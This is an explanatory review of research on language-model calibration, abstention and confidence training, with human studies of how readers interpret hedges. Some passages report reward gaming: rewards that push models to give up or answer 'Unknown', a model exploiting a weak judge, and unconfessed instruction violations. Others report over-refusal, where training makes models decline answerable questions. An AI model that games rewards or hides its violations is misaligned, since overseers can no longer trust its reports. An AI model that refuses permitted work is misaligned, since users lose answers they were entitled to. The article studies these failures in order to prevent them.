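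Letting s1.1 reason for longer had a similar effect. As the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it answered more of the answerable problems correctly, but it abstained about as often on one set of math problems and less often on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The researchers also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Learning from example answers and then from human preferences generally improved both accuracy and abstention, although abstention got worse on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, reduced abstention. Comparing these copies is a more direct test than comparing finished models because each copy starts from the one before it. The results suggest that the problem lies in what the training rewards,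 since the earlier stages improved accuracy without harming abstention overall.

The models' reasoning often expressed doubt that disappeared from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognize when a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models do so, without making them much more likely to decline answerable questions. They doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying weakness, but it prevented some unwarranted answers without retraining.

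Those models are now old, so researchers need to repeat the test on the leading ones of 2026. Evidence from newer models is mixed and indirect, since none of it measures how reasoning training affects abstention. Mythos 5.1's greater readiness to answer is a warning sign, and so is the fact that Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates more at high effort than at medium effort. But GPT-5 declined far more often than o3, although both are reasoning models. OpenAI also says Astra asks focused questions when missing information could change the answer, as the dog question requires.

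### Better confidence ratings from the same kind of training

In another experiment, reasoning appeared to reduce overconfidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same base models. Each model answered a question and then chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

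The table shows two pairs of models on two sets of factual questions. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result first, then the reasoning model's. The ordinary Qwen model was also the baseline for s1.1 in *AbstentionBench*.

| Models and question set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| GLM, TriviaQA | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
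| Qwen, NonambigQA | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM, NonambigQA | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |

Reasoning barely changed accuracy on TriviaQA and lowered it on NonambigQA, so better answers can't explain the better calibration. On TriviaQA, the Qwen pair's AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose only slightly. This suggests that most of the pair's calibration gain came from adjusting how much confidence was stated. The ordinary model had put more than 80% of its answers in the two highest confidence levels. The GLM pair improved more at separating right answers from wrong ones.

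Yoon and colleagues attribute the gains to the way the models try alternatives and go back over their reasoning. Reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they worked through a question, and it became significantly worse when the researchers removed these steps from the text. Non-reasoning models also improved when examples in the prompt showed them how to reason this way. Just telling a model to think about its confidence helped much less.

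These results are compatible with those of *AbstentionBench*. Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence rating on questions that had answers, while Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether models would volunteer that a question had no answer. Several of Yoon's reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence even when instructed to, so the researchers had to insert text to make them do it. Reasoning can therefore produce useful evidence of doubt that a model leaves out of an ordinary reply, which matters because chatbot users seldom ask for a confidence rating.

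### Deciding when to search and what to trust

Yona and colleagues argue that even a model that can look everything up needs to know what it doesn't know, so that it can decide when to search and how much to trust what it finds.

The strength of this reply depends on how reliable search is. The earlier model is right on 90% of the 50 questions it is confident about and 30% of the other 50. Suppose search gives the right answer 85% of the time on either kind. Searching for every question would give 85 right answers. Searching only for the 50 doubtful ones would give 87.5 (45 from memory and 42.5 from search) with half the searches. A model that couldn't tell the two groups apart and searched for a random 50 questions would get only 72.5 right.

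If search were right 95% of the time, however, always searching would give 95 right answers and selective search would give 92.5. Self-knowledge would then save time and money but wouldn't improve accuracy. In this example, selective search is more accurate only when search is right less than 90% of the time. On FACTS's difficult search questions, models' accuracy on attempted questions ranged from 67% to 90%, but simple lookups may well be more reliable. The case for always searching is therefore stronger for a question about a capital city than for one that requires several sources.

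Current search agents (models that decide when to search and what to search for) often search when they don't need to. Yona and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 and 2026 that found systematic overuse of tools. FACTS can't measure this well, because its questions were selected as likely to need search, but its results show that more searches don't guarantee better answers. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with an average of 3.4 searches per question, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7 and got 67.3% right.

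Conflicts between sources and memory require a different judgment. Let p be the probability that the model's own answer is right and r the probability that a web page is right. If they give different answers, exactly one of them is right, and their errors are independent, the probability that the model is right becomes

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

If a page that is 80% reliable contradicts a model's answer, a model that started with 90% confidence should still give its own answer a 69% chance. A model that started with 60% confidence should drop to 27% and accept the page's answer. A model without a usable estimate of how likely its own answer is to be right can't distinguish these cases. It will sometimes replace a correct answer with an error if it always adopts the page's answer, and it will miss useful corrections if it always keeps its own.

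Yona and colleagues warn that models shouldn't accept whatever appears in their context, and want tests to penalize needless searches and misplaced trust in sources, even when the final answer is right. They don't measure how often current models handle such conflicts badly. The calculation shows why self-knowledge should help, but measuring the size of the problem in deployed search agents would take a separate test. A model would also need a good estimate of r, which it can't get just from knowing its own limits.

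### Why the remaining errors may be harder to notice

Greater accuracy reduces average overconfidence as long as confidence doesn't rise by as much. Accuracy on the FACTS memory questions that the Gemini models attempted rose from 64.5% to 77.6%. If both models had sounded 95% sure of every answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have shrunk from about 30 points to 17. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy but not how sure the answers sounded. The newer model declined to answer at almost the same rate as the older one, which suggests that it hadn't become more cautious, but its wording could still have changed.

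Errors also become harder to discover as they become rarer. In OpenAI's real-traffic data, 22.0% of o3's responses contained a major incorrect claim, compared with 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's. A user who checked ten random responses from one model and recognized every such error would have an 8% chance of finding none with o3 and a 61% chance with gpt-5-thinking. A gpt-5-thinking user who found none might then stop checking too early.

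It is less certain that each remaining error is more convincing than the errors that disappeared. Search and reasoning might remove the obvious mistakes first and leave those that fit a plausible explanation or come with a relevant-looking link. OpenAI's tests on flagged conversations can't settle this, because they start from mistakes that users noticed. A model could do much better on them while making errors that nobody flags. To test the idea, researchers would need to show readers errors from older and newer models on comparable questions, without naming the models, and count how many they catch from each.

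## Experiments that train models to state calibrated confidence

If a model's reward depends only on whether its answer is right, its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. At one point per right answer, a model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.6 points whether it states 60% confidence, 90% or none at all. To make stated confidence match accuracy, a developer has to reward both correct answers and calibrated confidence, and has to combine the two carefully because some combinations reward deliberately wrong answers.

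### A reward that depends on accuracy and confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it, and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

reward = y − (q − y)²

The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81.

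If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

For a given answer, the model gets its highest average score, p², by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is right. Since p² grows with p, the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right. When p is 0.6, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, and stating 90% reduces that by (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, to 0.27.

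Damani and colleagues call training with this reward reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They used it to train a pretrained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question normally comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. The researchers removed none, one or both of these, so the model often had to answer without enough information. They tested the model on new questions of this kind and on six other datasets covering trivia, math, science and common sense.

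| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model rating its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

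The second row is what a model would score if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point.

Discrimination improved less. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would score 0.24. Most of the gain could therefore have come from lowering confidence on every answer. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, separating right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, although they did worse on the other datasets.

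On those other sets, RLCR's calibration error was still 0.21, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question.

RLCR's reward mattered more for calibration than the model's written analysis of its uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write such an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

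In a second experiment, on math problems, RLCR matched correctness-only training on accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Damani and colleagues also tried training the model before RLCR on 500 example analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised AUROC on math from 0.67 to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect that the model forgot some of what it knew.

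Better-calibrated confidence can also improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. The winning answers were right more often than those chosen by a simple majority.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Without a reward for correctness, the highest expected score under the Brier penalty is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore scores at best −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model without the correctness reward, and its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four of their question sets.

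Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always solve the problem. If the Brier penalty counts double, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model scores better by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. With a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, the break-even point is about 65%.

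Tan and colleagues found the expected pattern in the Qwen model's accuracy on their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

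Doubling the penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Late in training, some models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On the original HotpotQA, with no paragraphs missing, the same two faulty rewards lowered accuracy by about a point or less. A developer who tested only on questions the model could usually answer might therefore miss the problem.

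Tan and colleagues also prove that a reward avoids this fault if it averages the scores from Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule over many thresholds. The RLCR reward is one such average. Suppose the threshold t is random, with density 2(1 − t), and the model answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t. A right answer then earns an average of

∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

and a wrong one loses

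∫₀^q 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = q²

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. A model that states its confidence accurately is in effect prepared for any threshold a user might choose.

A reward with the right incentives can still be hard to learn from. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under their safe rewards as largely similar to that under correctness-only training. But one of these rewards, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic penalties, left the model 13 to 20 points less accurate on a set of difficult math problems.

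### Confidence values the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, and models rarely state low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer each of a set of math questions ten times. Each model stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its replies, and its stated confidence clustered at a few high values even when its answers were wrong.

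This bunching slows learning. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states a particular confidence value, uᵢ the expected reward for stating it, and J the model's current average reward. The training signal that makes this value more or less likely is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

If a model states 20% confidence in only one of 1,000 replies, training provides very little signal in favor of 20%, even when 20% would be right. After RLCR training, one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was 39.1% less accurate on a hard math test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

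Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each training question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the share that were right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the share is 0.6, so right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. These targets average 0.6 and also teach the model to tell its better attempts from its worse ones. Because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1, the researchers then choose equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns the confidence targets for all of these answers but the reasoning only from the right ones.

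They tested this preparation with five kinds of reinforcement learning, on eight math tests and eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning. All the training questions were in math. These are the results for RLCR:

| Training | Accuracy, math | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, general | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
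| RLCR alone | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Here discrimination clearly improved, at least on math. Wang and colleagues write that RLCR alone lowered calibration error during training without raising AUROC, but on their math tests it raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824. On general questions, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the calibration error while AUROC fell, so the model had learned to state lower confidence without learning which answers called for it.

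CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for all five kinds of reinforcement learning without lowering average accuracy. Calibration error on general questions was still between 0.17 and 0.19 in every case, about twice RLCR's error on math.

When the model could choose only "low", "medium" or "high", its AUROC on math after both stages was 0.80, compared with 0.86 when it gave a percentage. Three labels can't express as many differences in confidence as a percentage can.

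A newer method, described in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), targets discrimination more directly. The paper argues that rewards like RLCR's score each answer separately, whereas a user who sets a limit on errors needs confidence scores that rank answers correctly across questions. The method calculates the threshold that would keep errors within that limit for a set of questions, and rewards confidence scores relative to that threshold. A second reward encourages models to give more finely graded scores than their usual round numbers.

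### Training towards internal confidence

RLCR and CalibSFT train a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy. Other methods train stated confidence to match the model's internal confidence, a goal called faithful uncertainty.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train models to attach a confidence score to every sentence. The main reward depends on how closely each score matches the agreement among the model's sampled answers. Additional rewards for accuracy and for calibration against the truth are meant to keep either from getting worse.

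The "metacognitive feedback" is a further step in which the model estimates what share of its own sentence scores are faithful. If the actual share is F and the estimate is F̂, then

Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)²

For replies with above-average faithfulness, the method multiplies that part of the training signal by 1 + Z. If three of a reply's four scores are close enough to the model's internal confidence, an estimate of 75% gives a multiplier of 2, and an estimate of 25% gives 1.75. After training, a second language model replaces the numbers in the replies with suitable hedges.

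Liu and colleagues trained four open models with up to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from one trivia set, then tested them on ten tasks, including long math solutions. The average faithfulness score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.54 to 0.83 for the Qwen model of the same size. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't use the self-estimates, the two models scored only 0.77 and 0.51. After rewriting to put the confidence into words, the scores were almost unchanged, at 0.82 and 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to make them more faithful. Accuracy didn't fall in either the Llama or the Qwen model.

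These gains carried over to new subjects better than those from training on truth. One likely reason is that the target depends only on how the model behaves, so it doesn't require knowing which subjects the model is bad at.

But a more faithful model isn't necessarily better calibrated to accuracy. Liu and colleagues used the Brier score to compare the models' internal confidence with their accuracy. For Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning gave a better score (0.20) than metacognitive feedback did (0.26), although the model's stated confidence was less faithful. For Qwen, metacognitive feedback gave the better score (0.19, against 0.26 for ordinary reinforcement learning). Liu and colleagues write that which kind of calibration should come first depends on the use.

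CogAlign mixes the two targets. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, sample ten answers to each question and start from the share that are right, A. They then adjust it using H, the semantic entropy of the wrong answers. If the model never declines, the confidence target is

A + 0.25 · (1 − A) · H/ln 10, if at least one answer is right

0.25 · (1 − H/ln 10), if none is right

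If six of the ten answers are right and the other four all give the same wrong answer, H is 0 and the target is 60%. If the four wrong answers all differ, the target is 66%, because no wrong answer is nearly as common as the right one. When all ten answers are wrong, the target is 25% if they agree and 0% if they all differ. The higher target for agreement reflects the model's internal confidence, but it misleads a reader who wants to know whether the answer is true, because the answer is wrong either way.

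The adjustment is small enough that the targets mostly follow the truth. On the two question sets used for training, calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.265 to 0.075 for a Llama model and from 0.273 to 0.078 for a Mistral model, with almost no change in accuracy. AUROC rose from 0.594 to 0.642 for Llama and from 0.610 to 0.727 for Mistral. Training on the share of right answers alone lowered ECE to 0.102 and 0.148, more than half of the full reduction for each model.

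CogAlign's results on four other sets were also mostly good, but it wasn't always the best method. On sports questions, the Llama model did better with Rewarding Doubt, an earlier method that uses a logarithmic penalty. With that method, the model had an ECE of 0.075 and an accuracy of 65.0%, compared with 0.140 and 59.3% with CogAlign.

### Training models to decline

Abstention training gives a model only two options, answering or declining. A simple approach is to find the questions a model gets wrong, replace their answers with "I don't know", and train the model on these examples. But the examples go out of date as training changes what the model knows. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters became more accurate during further training on 69% of the multiple-choice questions it had originally answered correctly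 less than half the time.

Reinforcement learning can avoid stale examples by checking the model's current answers. TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that this reward could make models decline every question. Early in training, the model's replies to many questions include wrong answers and refusals but no right answers. Refusals then earn the highest reward, so the model declines more and more often. Once it always declines, all its replies earn the same reward and it stops learning.

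KARL changes the reward according to what the model can currently do. If at least one of its sampled answers to a question is right, right answers earn 1 point, while wrong answers and refusals both lose 1. If none is right, refusals earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use an ordinary correctness reward instead, to keep the model from refusing too soon. When the researchers used the correctness reward for all the questions in that stage, the model stopped refusing altogether and never started again. This happened because training can't reward a reply the model no longer produces, which is the same cause Wang and colleagues identified for low confidence.

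The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. The last two columns subtract 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer.

| Method | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt inviting the model to decline | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −17 | −127 |
| Correctness reward only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 13 | −75 |
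| Fixed "I don't know" examples (R-Tuning) | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 6 | −30 |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23 | 0 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26 | −7 |

Gao and colleagues emphasize that KARL reduced errors and improved accuracy compared with prompting. But correctness-only training on the same questions raised accuracy much more. Compared with correctness-only training, KARL gave about 14 fewer right answers and 27 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is a good trade for many uses.

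KARL's rewards also favor answering at a lower chance of being right than TruthRL's do. Suppose KARL samples eight replies to a question, and seven of them attempt an answer, each with probability p of being right. If the eighth declines, it earns a point only if all seven are wrong, so its expected reward is 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1. If it answers, its expected reward is 2p − 1. The two are equal when p is about 20%, so the model gains by guessing whenever its chance of being right is higher than that. TruthRL's break-even point is 50%. This difference helps explain why KARL gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and why TruthRL does better when each error loses 3 points.

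The lower bar can't fully explain the difference, though. KARL answered 13 more questions per 100 than TruthRL and got about 8 more right. TruthRL evidently made the model decline questions that were worth answering even at a 50% threshold.

*REIN* (2026) similarly tests what the model currently knows. Both methods treat a single right answer as evidence of knowledge, but the model may just have been lucky if the question is easy to guess.

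Some methods of training models to abstain transfer better than others. On multiple-choice science questions, the untrained Llama model answered 81.7% correctly. After training with fixed "I don't know" examples, it declined to answer 87.8% of the questions and answered 10.3% of all questions correctly. Training with KARL instead kept accuracy at 80.0% and reduced wrong answers from 18.0% to 10.9%.

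*DeclineCraft* (2026) is a harsher outside test, using questions that models can answer either from retrieved documents or from their own knowledge. Three models trained to abstain declined more unanswerable questions than the models they were built from, but they also attempted fewer answerable ones. Accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for one version of a method called Trust-Align and from 57.9% to 24.5% for another. Other systems correctly answered 65.7% of the questions that the smaller version wrongly declined, compared with 68.5% of all the answerable questions, so the declined questions weren't especially hard. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, which was trained to decline whenever the documents lack the answer, but it shows that a rule learned in one setting can fail in another.

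Human ratings can cause the same problem. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) points out that raters who see only a refusal can't tell whether the model didn't know the answer or could have given it. Rewarding both kinds of refusal teaches the model to decline whenever the prompt offers that option.

Models may need very little training to handle questions with missing information. A prompt about when to abstain helped the models in *AbstentionBench*, and *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) proposes training models to behave the same way without the prompt. This training can't help when a model is confident in a wrong answer about an obscure date.

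### Training models to confess

Another approach trains the model to report honestly on its answer after giving it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the honesty of this report, and admitting a violation never lowers the reward for the answer. Keeping the two rewards separate removes any incentive to answer wrongly in order to get a better score on the report, but it also does nothing to improve the answer.

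In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure seems to be a share of all replies, including those without a violation, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate.

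The weak result for factual errors that Yona and colleagues cite comes from the underlying research by Joglekar and colleagues. OpenAI's post has no separate result for these errors, but almost all the missed confessions it describes came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't detected.

### Long answers and released models

Most of these experiments use questions with a single answer that is either right or wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their three outcomes of right, wrong and declined don't suit long or open-ended answers, and Tan and colleagues leave partial credit for later work. Liu and colleagues come closest to everyday use, with a separate score for every sentence. But their main target is the model's internal confidence, so their results don't show that the hedged sentences in a long answer are the ones most likely to be false.

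Apart from OpenAI's test of confessions, the main experiments here also used small models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may have better internal signals for training to use, but they may also be better at exploiting flaws in a reward, such as an incentive to give up on hard questions.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much leading developers use such training in the models they release. OpenAI calls confessions a proof of concept. According to The Decoder, OpenAI designed its small GPT-5 reasoning model to admit uncertainty much more often than o4-mini, but this describes the aim and not the method. Anthropic describes the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, only in general terms, as making the model an effective assistant whose behavior fits the company's stated values. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience is consistent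 with abstention training, but readers can't tell from a benchmark score how a developer achieved it.

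## Experiments with people: how readers interpret and use expressed confidence

Training can teach a model to state 60% confidence when it is right 60% of the time, but this helps only if readers treat a 60% answer differently from a 95% one. Researchers test this by showing people answers with and without hedges, percentages or labels. They measure whether people believe an answer, whether they accept it, and whether their final decisions are right. Each of these outcomes can change without the others, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable.

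### Belief, acceptance and decisions

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) showed people the predictions of a machine learning model. Before participants had seen how well the model performed, its stated confidence accounted for about 11% of the variation in whether they believed its predictions, but only 0.3% of the variation in how often they agreed with it, and the latter relationship could be due to chance. According to a summary in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), the accuracy that participants observed for themselves affected acceptance more than stated confidence did.

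People can also accept more of an assistant's replies without trusting it more. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. The assistant either answered at once or first asked two questions about their preferences. People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the reply and accepted more replies unchanged, including replies that broke a stated requirement. Their general trust in the assistant was no different, so the problem would not have shown up in a questionnaire about trust.

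Neither outcome shows whether decisions improve. A reader who becomes more skeptical of every answer rejects more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and the net effect depends on how many of each there are. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of acceptance, because people may reach the same answer on their own. In a medical experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people who never saw the AI's answers still matched them 58% of the time, compared with 81% for people who did.

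### What people think a confidence figure means

The largest of these studies, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), combines interviews with 8 people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151. All the participants were Americans who used AI at least once a month.

The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the reply was right, others as the share of the reply that was accurate or came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

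These readings lead to different behavior. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and carries the label "85% confident". One reader takes this to mean a 15% chance that the answer is wrong, another expects three of the 20 claims to be false, and a third sees no reason to check anything. The model's figure can be calibrated under only one of these readings.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to "high" or "low" because percentages seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague because nothing explained how the chatbot arrived at the number.

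In the survey, 79% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence about health, compared with 42% for games and role-play. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of their least common ways of checking an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Few of the people who say they want a confidence rating would therefore see one if it appeared only on request.

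### Six displays and a small effect

In the experiment, each participant studied one screenshot of a chat for at least 30 seconds. The user in the chat asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2 kg block accelerates under a force of 4 newtons, or what dose of labetalol treats high blood pressure. Some participants saw a right answer and others saw a wrong one: watering the plant every day, an acceleration of 8 instead of 2, or a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

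There were six displays:

- no indicator
- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons with wording to match, such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63 on average on a five-point scale. Plain confidence labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages did, but accuracy ratings did not differ reliably between any two displays.

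Comparing displays in this way is a weak test of confidence information, because each confidence display showed high confidence to some people and low confidence to others. A display that worked properly would raise belief in the first group and lower it in the second, so its average could stay the same. It is more informative to compare high with low confidence. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low at 3.62. The difference, about a sixth of a standard deviation, is very small for labels as far apart as 85% and 30%. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators worked less well for medical questions, but when they tested perceived accuracy, they found no sign that the effect depended on the topic, the format or whether the answer was right.

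After participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of display made no detectable difference to their trust. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong.

Overall, trust fell further among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people judge confident errors more harshly, and suggest that developers should prefer cautious labels. But high-confidence answers also got better ratings to begin with, and losing that initial advantage would by itself have made trust fall further. The size of the gap depended on whether the answer was right, which is some evidence for their interpretation, but the effect was tiny.

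### How people read hedging phrases

Words can have a much larger effect than these labels did. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by each of dozens of phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
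| I'm pretty certain it's | 80% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

This scale is clear at the ends but less reliable in the middle. Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. If so, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is four responses and could easily be due to chance. The phrases that people trusted least also combine an admission of doubt with "maybe", so the table can't show the effect of either alone.

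The 52% figure means that people relied on the answer in about half of the responses, not that everyone read "pretty sure" as an even chance. People may have understood the phrase differently, or they may have agreed on its meaning but needed different levels of certainty before relying on an answer. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which people differed widely on what counts as "very confident".

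Such differences are a problem for faithful uncertainty, which requires a model to choose words that convey its internal confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident and writes "probably". Half of its readers take this to mean 50%, and the other half take it to mean 90%. The word conveys the model's confidence correctly on average, but every reader is off by 20 percentage points. A percentage would avoid this problem, but the interviews show that people also disagree about what a percentage measures.

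People also disagree about why a model hedges. In the 2024 medical experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 186 people who had seen hedges to explain them. Most (102) thought the AI had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability, following a rule about medical advice or trying to seem more human. Someone who sees a hedge as a legal disclaimer has little reason to check the answer more carefully.

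### When hedges improve decisions

That experiment also provides some of the best evidence that hedges can improve decisions. The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For one of these groups, a random half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw general hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted to use the system.

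| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Final answers right | Wish to use the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges on half of them | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| General hedges on half of them | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 points, even though the researchers placed them at random, so a hedge gave no clue about which answers were wrong. The hedges seem to have helped by leading people to better sources. In the first-person group, people said they had used their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Poelitz and colleagues cite this experiment as finding no improvement in accuracy, but that is true only of the general hedges, whose effect wasn't statistically significant.

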